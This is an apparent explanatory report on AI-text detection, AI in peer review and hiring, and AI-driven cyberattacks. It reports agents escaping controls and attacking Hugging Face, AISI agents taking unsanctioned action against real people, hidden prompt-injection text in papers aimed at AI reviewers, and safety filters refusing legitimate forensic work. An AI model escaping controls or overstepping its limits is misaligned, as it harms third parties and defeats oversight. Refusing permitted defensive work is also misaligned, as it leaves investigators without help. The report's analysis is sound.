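Most of Originality.ai's false alarms were on fiction, so its rate for essays may well be lower. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 495 passages, but their error rates may still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags 0.6 percent of human texts would make no mistakes on 495 independent passages about one time in twenty, yet it would wrongly flag work by 57 of the 9,500 honest students. Epoch AI took five passages from each author, so the passages are not fully independent and the uncertainty is somewhat larger.

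Companies that sell detectors claim lower false positive rates. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a rate of 0.004 percent for Pangram on academic essays, or 4 in 100,000, and cites a rate of 0.51 percent for its competitor Turnitin, or about 500 in 100,000. A company's comparison of itself with a competitor deserves some suspicion, but the difference between those rates would matter a lot to a large university. Several universities have decided not to use Turnitin's AI detector because of false positives, according to Thorat and Caines.

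A detector usually gives each text a score, and users can adjust the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. Jabarian and Imas suggest setting a maximum acceptable rate of false accusations, then comparing how much AI text each detector catches within that limit. With a limit of 0.5 percent, Pangram was the only one of the four detectors they tested that kept its accuracy.

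### The theoretical limit

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to expect detection to get harder. Their result uses the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and AI text. For any property a text could have, the share of AI texts with that property may differ from the share of human texts with it, and TV is the largest such difference. It ranges from 0, when the two kinds of text are statistically identical, to 1, when they never overlap.

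At TV = 0.2, no test can flag AI texts more than 20 percentage points more often than it flags human ones. A detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can therefore catch at most 21 percent of AI texts. In general,

share of AI texts caught ≤ share of human texts flagged + TV,

and the share caught cannot exceed 1.

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random AI text above a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve that plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts flagged. At best, this curve starts at a height of TV and rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, then stays there. Adding the area under the sloping part to the area under the flat part gives

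AUROC ≤ [(1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV)] + TV = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At TV = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, however clever the detector.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text to shrink as language models improved. Estimating TV for real text is extremely hard, but in simplified tests they found that larger versions of GPT-2 came closer to human text than smaller ones. In *Uncertainty in Authorship*, Ganie (2025) goes further and argues that training pushes a model's output towards human writing, so reliable detection must eventually fail. Ganie's claim is about the limit of this process, and he does not measure how close today's models are to it.

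Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but point out that it applies to a single sample. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can look at hundreds of posts. If a certain phrase appears in 60 percent of AI posts and 40 percent of human posts, an observer judging by one post would be right 60 percent of the time. Going by the majority of 25 independent posts from one account raises this to about 85 percent, and using 101 posts raises it to about 98 percent. A longer text helps in much the same way, because each sentence adds some evidence.

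With enough samples, detection is possible in principle as long as human and AI text differ at all. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of text, so halving the distance means collecting about four times as many. But a teacher may have only one short essay. More samples help only if they have the same origin, and a student who used AI for this essay may have written the previous ten without it.

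The 2026 results suggest that this limit is not yet the main obstacle. The same theory caps a detector's accuracy at (1 + TV)/2 when human and AI texts are equally common. An accuracy of 99 percent therefore implies a TV of at least about 0.98, so even after three years of better models, ordinary AI writing and human writing barely overlap in the settings that Ren and colleagues tested. Detectors fail mostly because they have learned to recognise older AI text, and people can produce AI text that looks different without matching the statistics of human writing.

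### Rewriting against the detector

People who want to pass AI text off as their own can now use AI rewriting tools, often called humanizers, or have a model imitate a particular person's writing. They can also keep revising a text until a detector no longer flags it.

Maier, Zaiss and Bayer (2026), in *Beating the Style Detector*, tested this last approach in May. They had texts such as thank-you letters and apologies from 81 people, and AI imitations of each person's style. They trained a detector on the material for some of these people, then chose the five imitations of the others that it most confidently labelled as AI-written. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote each one twenty times and received the detector's score after every attempt. A positive score meant AI and a negative one meant human.

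The average score for the five texts fell from +3.13 to −0.16, and each text's score had dropped and was still falling when the experiment stopped. Two texts were reclassified as "human", and a third came within 0.04 of the threshold. But five texts is a very small sample, and the detector was a simple one that the researchers had built themselves and did not update while the agent worked. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can use a detector's score, but much weaker evidence of how quickly one could beat a commercial detector.

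The same study found that a detector's score can overstate how well it works. A similar detector separated GPT-5.5's imitations from human texts with an AUROC of 0.931, but using text length alone gave 0.880. The detector had mostly learned the length of GPT-5.5's answers, which anyone could change.

Retraining the detector after each attack gives only limited protection. In each round of their experiment, Ren and colleagues retrained a conventional detector on all the earlier rewrites, then set their agent against the new version. The agent needed more attempts in later rounds but beat the detector every time, and in the last round the detector caught only 49 percent of AI text. This is close to a self-feeding loop, because each side's AI creates more work for the other's. However, the researchers started every round themselves and stopped after three.

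A detector that kept adjusting to the unlabelled texts it received did better, catching 99 percent of AI text in the last round. The idea is that AI texts resemble one another even when each looks human by itself, so a large batch reveals a pattern that a single text does not. A company that receives a steady stream of submissions could use this method, but a person with one suspicious document could not, unless they had access to a service that did. It is also unclear whether the method would keep up with many years of change in human writing.

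### Images, voice and video

The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues derived holds for any two kinds of data, so it covers pictures and sound as well as text. Detection can be harder in practice, because a person may have to judge a recording on the spot. Roy and colleagues mention a call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in January 2024. An imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Someone who answers such a call has only one short sample to judge, heard over a poor line.

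Detectors of fake images, voices and videos have also done much worse on real cases than on laboratory tests. The benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) uses images, audio and videos that circulated in 2024. The AUROC of leading open-source detectors was 45 to 50 percent lower on it than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but fell short of human forensic analysts. Both the fakes and the detectors are now about two years old, so these results are better evidence that laboratory scores can mislead than of how well today's products work.

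### People as detectors

Most people are probably bad at recognising AI writing, which is what we would expect if only AI could do it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by language models. The four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, which is hardly better than chance. They still rated their certainty at 4 out of 5 on average.

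The other five often used language models for writing or editing. On the same articles, each of them caught about 93 percent of the AI texts on average and wrongly flagged 3 or 4 percent of the human ones, without any training or feedback. They went on to judge 300 articles in all, including some that a model had paraphrased or deliberately made to sound human. When Russell and colleagues took the majority verdict of the five, it was wrong on one article:

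| | AI articles caught | Caught among those made to sound human | Human articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five practised readers | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Pangram, version trained on rewritten text | 99.3% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 46.7% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 66.7% | 6.7% | 1.3% |

The practised readers looked for words that language models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone. Russell and colleagues put the practised readers' clues into a guide and gave it to a general-purpose language model. The model detected plain AI text reasonably well but missed nearly all the AI articles made to sound human.

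Individual readers were less reliable than the group. One of the five caught nearly every article by the earlier models but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of the o1-pro articles made to sound human. The study also covers few readers, one kind of writing, and models from 2024. Ren and colleagues say that people have trouble recognizing AI-written scientific abstracts by eye, although they did not test readers as Russell and colleagues did.

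So some people can recognise AI text, at least for the models and articles in that study. The difficulty is again volume. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article. At that rate, a panel of five would cost $10 per essay, or $100,000 for the 10,000 essays in the earlier example. If the panel read only the 863 essays that a detector flagged, the cost would fall to $8,630. The panel would probably clear many of the 365 honest students whose essays were flagged, and it could give written reasons for its verdict on the others. It would not find any AI-written essay that the detector had missed.

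## What happens when papers and job applications are written and judged by AI?

Journal editors and employers have traditionally relied on people to read what other people wrote. AI now does much of the writing and some of the reading. Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show whether a paper is sound or whether an applicant can do the job.

Scholarly publishing is the better documented case. When researchers submit a paper to a journal, an editor may reject it straight away (a "desk rejection") or send it to a few other researchers for peer review, which is usually unpaid. Large computer science conferences work in much the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, surveyed 230 studies and institutional records on AI in this process and arranged them into six steps:

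1. Production: AI makes papers cheaper and faster to write.
2. Automated evaluation: reviewers and conferences use AI to get through them.
3. Manipulation: authors adapt their papers to what AI reviewers reward.
4. Defence: journals and conferences bring in rules, detectors and traps.
5. Evasion: authors and reviewers find ways around these.
6. Long-run feedback: the resulting papers and reviews become material for later AI systems, which write and judge more papers.

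Publishing would contain a self-reinforcing loop if each step led to the next and the last led back to the first. Wang and colleagues found plenty of evidence for each of the early steps, but few studies of whether one step leads to another. They consider long-run feedback and the evasion of real rules only weakly established.

### How much of the growth in papers is due to AI?

The AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science* analysed all 6,957 first submissions the journal received from January 2021 to February 2026 (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, *More Versus Better*, 2026). The journal received 42 percent more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. The task force ran the abstracts through the AI-text detector Pangram and found that the number of submissions with little or no AI writing had fallen, so AI-assisted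 submissions accounted for the whole increase.

This doesn't quite show that AI caused the increase. If a researcher uses AI to draft a paper they would have submitted anyway, the paper moves from one category to the other without adding to the total. The task force's evidence on incentives is more convincing. Many business schools reward publication in a list of 24 journals compiled by the University of Texas at Dallas. The task force took 48 schools that had published much more in those journals after the list appeared in 2005, and matched them with 48 schools that had similar earlier records but had responded less. After ChatGPT's release, both total and AI-assisted submissions grew more at the schools that had responded more to the list. AI seems to have made it easier to pursue a reward that already existed, although the task force warns that its measure of incentives is noisy.

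Editors turned away most of the heavily AI-written papers:

| Pangram's AI score for the abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT's release | Desk rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The editors were probably judging quality without knowing which papers AI had written. Papers in the bottom row made up 10 percent of submissions but only about 6 percent of those that reached reviewers, so human screening worked, though it took up the editors' time. "But the humans are getting tired," Gartenberg and colleagues write. They also found that AI use no longer significantly predicted rejection when they compared papers by the same author. The gap in the table may therefore reflect who relies heavily on AI more than what AI does to a given person's work.

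The growth is faster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Wang and colleagues report estimates by Samsun Knight (2026) that submissions there grew by 25 percent a year before ChatGPT and 59 percent a year afterwards. At the new rate, submissions would double about every year and a half instead of every three years.

However, most of these papers are about AI, which has become a very popular subject. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the growth in computer science papers, including those at ICLR, to a growing number of authors. It also found that established authors on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, raised their output by more than 40 percent, while newcomers who published less kept the average nearly flat. AI may well have helped the established authors, but we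 can't tell how much from the conference's growth.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect on individual authors. They studied 2.1 million papers on three such websites and estimated that authors who adopted AI increased their output by 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that a detector flagged as AI-assisted. Wang and colleagues report that Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) objected that this design cannot show how AI affected output.

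Suppose a detector flags one paper in twenty at random. An author who writes ten papers a year has a 40 percent chance of at least one flag, while an author who writes two has a 10 percent chance. The supposed date of adoption will therefore tend to fall when an author's output is already rising, so later output will look high compared with earlier years. Renault and his coauthors ran simulations in which AI had no effect, and the method still produced increases of a similar size. AI may still make researchers more productive, but the figures of 36 to 60 percent are not good evidence for it.

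Contaldi (2026) avoids the problem by ignoring authors and detectors and simply counting monthly submissions to arXiv. Outside computer science, these grew at a steady 8 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with large gains for many authors. Growth then sped up between December 2025 and February 2026, after the release of models that could work by themselves for long stretches. Since then, submissions outside computer science have run 17 percent above their trend. The AI categories showed no such break, so this is not just more of the boom in AI research. It has lasted less than a year, though, and the timing could be a coincidence. (Contaldi had an AI agent carry out the analysis and write the first draft.)

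AI systems can also produce entire papers. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) produced 166 papers on 67 topics in AI. Wang and colleagues report that 140 of them received an average score of 3.17 across 282 reviews, on a scale modelled on ICLR's, where the top mark is 10. Only about 16 of the 140 averaged 6 or more, and a common weakness was too little experimental evidence. At that rate, reviewers would have to read almost nine machine-made papers to find each one that averaged at least 6, so even bad papers create work.

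### Reviewers turn to AI

Many reviewers started using AI before their conferences had decided what to do about it. For ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. A detector classed about 21 percent of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI in more than half, according to figures cited in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). In management research, Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III* reports that over 30 percent of the journal's reviews had some AI involvement. Heavily AI-generated reviews were harder to read than human reviews and focused more on theory and less on data.

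In an official experiment, AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review a clearly labelled AI review. The system wrote them all in less than a day. The reviews gave no score or recommendation and did not replace any human reviewers, so people had just as many reviews to write. In 5,834 survey responses, participants often preferred the AI reviews to human ones for their technical accuracy and suggestions.

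The most careful comparison of the quality of human and AI reviews is probably *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2 percent for the best-rated human review of each paper. But GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews repeated one another much more than human reviews did.

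That repetition matters because a paper normally has several reviewers so that each can catch what the others miss. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) measured how much reviewers' criticisms of the same ICLR paper overlapped. The overlap was about 12 percent for the 2026 conference and about 21 percent for the 2027 one, whose reviewers wrote in autumn 2026. More reviewers may be putting the same paper into similar language models, which would explain the increase, but nobody has established the cause. Complaints about unclear writing fell from 24 percent of criticisms in 2020–2022 to 10 percent, perhaps because AI had polished the papers.

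Dycke and Gurevych (2026), whom Wang and colleagues cite, report a more worrying result. They made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 of these, the edit broke the reasoning, for example by removing the support for a central claim, and in the other 540 it made only surface changes. The AI reviewers they tested gave both kinds about the same scores. An AI reviewer can therefore make many reasonable criticisms of a paper and still fail to notice that its argument doesn't work.

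People can still do this kind of checking when they have the time. In a randomised study, 103 teams tried to judge whether published research could be reproduced. Human-only teams succeeded in 94 percent of cases, AI-assisted teams in 91 percent, and AI-led teams in about 37 percent. Peer review seems to lack reviewers' time much more than skill, which weakens the case that only AI could do the work.

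Reviewers' use of AI may already be affecting which papers conferences accept. Russo Latona and colleagues (2025) estimated that at least 15.8 percent of reviews at ICLR 2024 were AI-assisted. When they matched similar papers, those with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. For borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points. The researchers had to infer AI use from the text of the reviews.

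Review scores may also have become less informative. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) found that, among ICLR papers built around mathematical proofs, the correlation between review scores and later citations fell from 0.55 for the 2019 to 2023 conferences to 0.38 for 2024 and 2025. But the newer papers have had little time to collect citations, and in 2025 ICLR began requiring every submission to have an author registered to review, which may have brought in less experienced reviewers.

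### Papers written for an AI reader

The loop continues only if AI reviews lead to more writing. At least one good experiment, summarised by Wang and colleagues, has tested this. Researchers randomly chose which of 31,020 arXiv manuscripts would receive tailored AI feedback, and the feedback raised the share of authors who revised their paper within a month by 12.55 percent relative to the others. If 10 authors in 100 would have revised anyway, about 11 would do so after getting the feedback. That is roughly one extra revision per hundred AI reviews, a very small loop gain, and authors may have made some of those revisions without using AI. However, the test is weak because authors could ignore the feedback. An author whose acceptance depends on the review has much more reason to respond.

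Some researchers try to win over AI reviewers without improving the science. In July 2025 an audit found 18 arXiv papers with hidden text telling AI reviewers to be favourable. Ordinary rewriting can also work. In a 2026 experiment, Yang and others repeatedly revised the presentation of a set of papers in response to AI reviewers' comments, leaving the evidence unchanged. They succeeded in 75 percent of attempts and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. The reviewers sometimes softened or dropped criticisms of weaknesses that had not been fixed.

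Baumann and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gain of 0.45 points from rewriting alone, and Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found that repeated revision against an AI reviewer did not reliably help. Manipulation is also hard to define, since a clearer explanation can deserve a better score. Presentation can sway human reviewers too, but no colleague would agree to read a hundred drafts, whereas an author can run that many past an AI reviewer and submit the one it scores highest. Researchers have shown in experiments that it is possible to manipulate AI reviewers and have found attempts in real papers, but there is little evidence that this has changed the decisions of journals or conferences.

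Journals and conferences have responded with caps and fees, among other measures. From October 2026, arXiv accepts no more than two submissions a month from any one person, according to *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026). Conferences have also tried to identify reviewers who delegate their reviews to a language model. Detectors are hard to use for this because many conferences let reviewers polish their wording with AI, and commercial detectors sometimes class a polished human review as fully AI-generated.

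A cleverer approach is for organisers to hide a marker in the paper that causes a language model to include a particular phrase or citation in its review. When Rao and colleagues (2025) tested markers that called for a random citation, the citation appeared in 98.6 percent of AI-written reviews on average. ICML, another machine learning conference, used hidden markers in 2026 to catch reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. People checked the suspicious cases by hand before the conference imposed any sanctions. Organisers need hardly any AI of their own for this, because the reviewer's language model produces the evidence.

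Reviewers who know about the trap could presumably clean the file first or have another model rewrite the review. Rewriting can weaken such markers, as it weakens detectors. But Wang and colleagues found hardly any research that follows a real conference as it introduces a defence, people find ways around it, and the conference adjusts. The closest evidence comes from Yongyuan He and Yi Bu (2026), who found that AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. This suggests that the policies did little, although a proper test would need to compare each journal before and after it adopted its policy.

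### From published papers back to AI systems

The last link, from the scholarly record back to new papers, partly exists. Developers already train language models on published papers, and some train automated reviewers on large collections of conference reviews. A system called SPARK uses an evaluator trained on public reviews to decide which machine-generated research ideas to keep. Another system trains a model called Scientific Thinker to propose ideas that a second model, trained on citation data, rates highly. If AI-written reviews are narrower or more lenient than human ones, systems like these could learn the same tendencies.

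However, nobody has yet traced the full path, which would mean identifying a particular AI-written paper or review, showing that a later model had learned from it, and showing that this changed what the model wrote or recommended. Wang and colleagues therefore treat long-run feedback as possible, without evidence that anything harmful has completed the loop.

### When a good letter costs nothing

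Employers can't observe a job applicant's ability directly, so they rely on signals of it. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal can be useful even if it has no value in itself, as long as it is easier for able people to acquire than for others.

Suppose a letter tailored to the job is worth $5 to an applicant because it improves their prospects. A capable programmer, who quickly understands what the job involves, can write one with $2 worth of effort, while a weak programmer would need $10 worth. Only the capable programmer bothers to write one, so the employer can tell the two apart. If a language model can write an equally good letter for either of them for a few cents, both send one. The letters then no longer help the employer tell the applicants apart, even though they are better than before.

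In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this on Freelancer.com, a website where people and firms hire freelancers for short tasks. They used data on about 61,000 small coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications for them between January 2021 and July 2024. Each application had a price and a short written proposal. They used a language model to score how well each proposal addressed the job, from 0 to 18, and marked down proposals that were near copies of others by the same worker. They checked a sample of these scores against human readers. For most workers, they also had the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

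In that period, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were also more likely to complete the job successfully if hired, so employers preferred them. The last two rows of the table show this preference as the price cut that would have improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a typical (one standard deviation) improvement in tailoring or reputation.

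| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer seriously considered, per job | about 12 | about 17 |
| Average tailoring score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut equivalent to better tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Price cut equivalent to a better reputation | $28 | $46 |

The "after" figures for tailoring and for the two price cuts come from late March to July 2024. By then proposals were better tailored, but employers valued tailoring less. According to the paper's summary, employers were no longer willing to pay much for it, although by this measure it kept more than half of its value. Tailoring also no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the best tailored tended to come from the workers who had spent the least time on them.

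Employers had more than twice as many applicants as before but filled slightly fewer of their jobs, so each application was less than half as likely to succeed.

Employers needed another filter and seem to have found one in the website's reputation score, which depends mostly on a worker's record there. They could use it without buying any new AI, but it is a poor substitute for the proposals. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and the other visible facts about workers explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that the proposals used to reveal. Even a capable newcomer has no record there.

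They then simulated hiring if written proposals became completely useless as signals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These widely quoted numbers come from a model fitted to pre-ChatGPT data, and nobody has observed such a shift in actual hiring. Since tailoring kept some of its value in 2024, the real effect up to then was probably smaller.

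The simulation also suggests that employers would hire less able people but pay them less, and would end up very slightly better off overall. Workers as a group would lose about 4 percent of what they gain from the market. Employers on this website might therefore have little reason to pay for an AI screening tool. A bad permanent hire could hurt a hospital or law firm much more.

The study has other limits. It compares two periods in which much else changed, including how programmers work, and it can identify AI-written proposals only when workers used the website's own tool. It also covers only applicants' use of AI. If employers use language models to read applications, applicants will have the same reason as authors to find out what the models rate highly and write for it. But the Freelancer.com data contain no evidence of this, so the case for a self-feeding loop is weaker in hiring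 than in publishing.

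## Are AI-driven attacks too fast for human defenders?

A company under attack cannot make the attacker wait the way a journal editor who falls behind can delay authors, so the shortage in cybersecurity may be of speed.

Defenders have two deadlines. The longer one is for fixing flaws in software, which attackers can exploit to break in until the maker releases a correction (a patch) and the organisations that run the software install it. The shorter one begins once an attacker is inside. Intruders usually enter through one computer or account and then have to reach more valuable ones. *Breakout time* is the time from the first break-in to the first such move. A defender who cuts off the first machine within that time can usually keep the damage small.

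### Minutes to spread, weeks to patch

Attackers have become faster on both counts, while organisations have become slower at patching. The breakout times below come from the security company CrowdStrike, as reported in Kiteworks' *CrowdStrike Drops Its 2026 Global Threat Report*. Google's figures on exploitation and discovery are from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* and from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Verizon's figures on patching are from Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

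| | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average breakout time, criminal intrusions | 98 minutes (2021) | 29 minutes |
| Average time from patch to exploitation | 63 days (2018) | −7 days |
| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days |
| Median time before anyone discovers an intruder | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |

The negative number means that attackers were, on average, already using a flaw a week before its patch came out.

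A breakout time of 29 minutes leaves a human analyst very little time to respond. If an alert takes 5 minutes to reach an analyst, who needs 15 minutes to get to it and 30 to investigate, the intruder has moved on 21 minutes before the analyst finishes. In the fastest case that CrowdStrike (2026) recorded, breakout took 27 seconds, and in another case the attackers began copying data out within four minutes.

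A response within seconds has to be automatic, but it doesn't have to use AI. A fixed rule can disconnect a computer that starts behaving in a forbidden way. The argument for AI is that it may be better at judging which alerts are real, and errors are disruptive. If 10 of a company's 10,000 daily alerts are real, and the system wrongly disconnects a machine for 1 percent of the others, it disconnects about 100 healthy machines a day. Attackers don't have to worry about such errors, Suchit Karnik of the technology firm RAH Infotech told Business Standard.

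The last row of the table suggests that many defenders lose for reasons other than speed. If nobody notices an intruder for two weeks, it hardly matters whether an analyst would have needed 20 minutes or 50. In espionage cases, the median time to detection was 122 days. AI might well help defenders notice intruders, but in these cases they need better detection more than superhuman speed.

It is also unclear how much of the acceleration AI caused. Average breakout time had already halved by 2024, to 48 minutes, and the time to exploitation was falling before language models could write useful attack code. Kutscher, who works at Google's incident response business, Mandiant, says the typical time criminals took to hand over a hacked network to a second group, such as a ransomware gang, fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is because the first group now often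 installs the second group's software during the break-in, which doesn't require AI.

### Who is counting

CrowdStrike sells protection against fast attacks. Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws, makes a similar argument about patching in *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. Its researchers examined 52 flaws with a known date of first confirmed attack and found that 46 were attacked before the average organisation had installed the patch. Qualys concludes that defence must become autonomous, which is the kind of defence it sells.

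The comparison is limited evidence that human defenders are too slow. Attackers used 26 of the 52 flaws before disclosure and another three on the day of disclosure, so faster patching could have done little or nothing for the first victims of those 29. For 17 of the flaws, faster patching might have beaten the first attack. Qualys also compares the first attack anywhere in the world with the average organisation's repair time, but most organisations are not the first victim. The 52 flaws are not a random sample either, and Qualys accepts that they may lean towards the famous ones.

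Patching speed matters a great deal for everyone after the first victim. Attackers used a flaw in Cisco's network software 30 days before its disclosure, and the average organisation then took 263 days to fix it. Patching within a week would have cut that exposure by more than eight months.

Qualys blames patching delays on a "human ceiling". In 2025, 63 percent of the machines affected by a critical flaw were still unpatched a week after the flaw joined the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, up from 56 percent in 2022. But much of the delay comes from a long tail of forgotten servers, remote laptops and machines that somebody put off patching. For one widely used component, the mean repair time was 5.4 times the median. Defenders can patch a forgotten server without working at machine speed, once they know it exists.

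Fully independent data are scarce. Verizon's report pools records from police forces, emergency response teams and many companies, so it is broader than one seller's customer list. But Verizon, like Google, sells security services, and it worked with Qualys on its analysis. Verizon's and Google's figures are decent evidence that organizations patch slowly and attackers exploit flaws early, but poor evidence that only AI could change this.

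### What AI attackers have done so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude Code. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, returns to the case. The attackers got into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The AI carried out many stages of the operation itself, including deciding what to do next and what data to collect, whereas earlier attackers had mostly asked AI for advice or code.

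Outsiders could not see how the attackers used Claude, so they must rely largely on Anthropic's account of how autonomously it acted. Anthropic also gave the campaign the maximum score on a risk scale that the company had designed itself. Such attacks were unusual even among the misuse that Anthropic caught. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used it to move through a victim's network. The share of accounts that the company rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

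The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well models can attack simulated company networks. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps from first contact to the attacker's final goal. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

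These networks are small, and the tests start with the attacker already inside. There are no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can carry out a long sequence of attack steps, but not that it can do so while somebody is trying to stop it. In a University of Toronto test described by Business Standard, an agent running on a freely available model needed about a week to take over nearly 70 percent of the machines in a virtual company network.

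AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks a model can complete at least 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since exceeded that trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure the newest models' limits.

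### How Hugging Face noticed and responded

The best-documented attack by AI agents on a working company happened in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents got into its internal systems, stole credentials and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it did not know who was behind it.

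The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it had been testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and that the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. So no criminal directed the attack, and the main model involved was unreleased.

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort real warnings from everyday noise in its security records, and this system flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the attacking agents had done. They recovered a record of about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, according to extracts skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That averages nearly three actions a minute, day and night. The company gave the record to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the events and separated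 real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The first models Hugging Face tried refused to help. The records were full of real attack commands, and the commercial providers' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

AI clearly helped the investigation, but the steps that ended the attack were conventional. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. None of these steps required anyone to match the agents' pace of three actions a minute. The agents had been inside for about two and a half days, so AI detection had not produced a response at machine speed. Afterwards the company improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder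 within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that some of the delay came from getting the warning to a person at the weekend, rather than from how slowly people think.

The damage to customers seems to have been small. Schneier (2026) notes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents opened five customer datasets, which appear to relate to hacking tests and their solutions. We can't tell how much worse the damage would have been if the defenders had not used AI, since the agents may have had no other targets.

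OpenAI was slower to notice the attack than its victim, Hugging Face. It had missed warning signs for weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When it asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026). Access to some of the most capable AI in the world evidently does not guarantee quick detection. AISI has since disclosed that agents in one of its own tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

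### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

AI also makes work for defenders when people use it to help them. When someone reports a flaw, the software's maintainers have to confirm that it is real, work out how serious it is and write a patch, which thousands of other organisations must then install. AI has made flaws much easier to find. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* argues that reports now arrive faster than they can be handled, and that some programmes that pay for reports have already closed as a result.

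The backlog was growing before AI added much to it. In Verizon's data, which end in October 2025, a typical organisation had 50 percent more critical flaws to patch than a year earlier, while the share that organisations fixed completely fell from 38 to 26 percent. These figures suggest that organisations fixed about the same number of flaws in both years. An organisation with 100 such flaws in the first year would have fixed 38, and with 150 in the second year it would have fixed 39. The calculation is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but organisations seem to have the same problem as the code reviewers.

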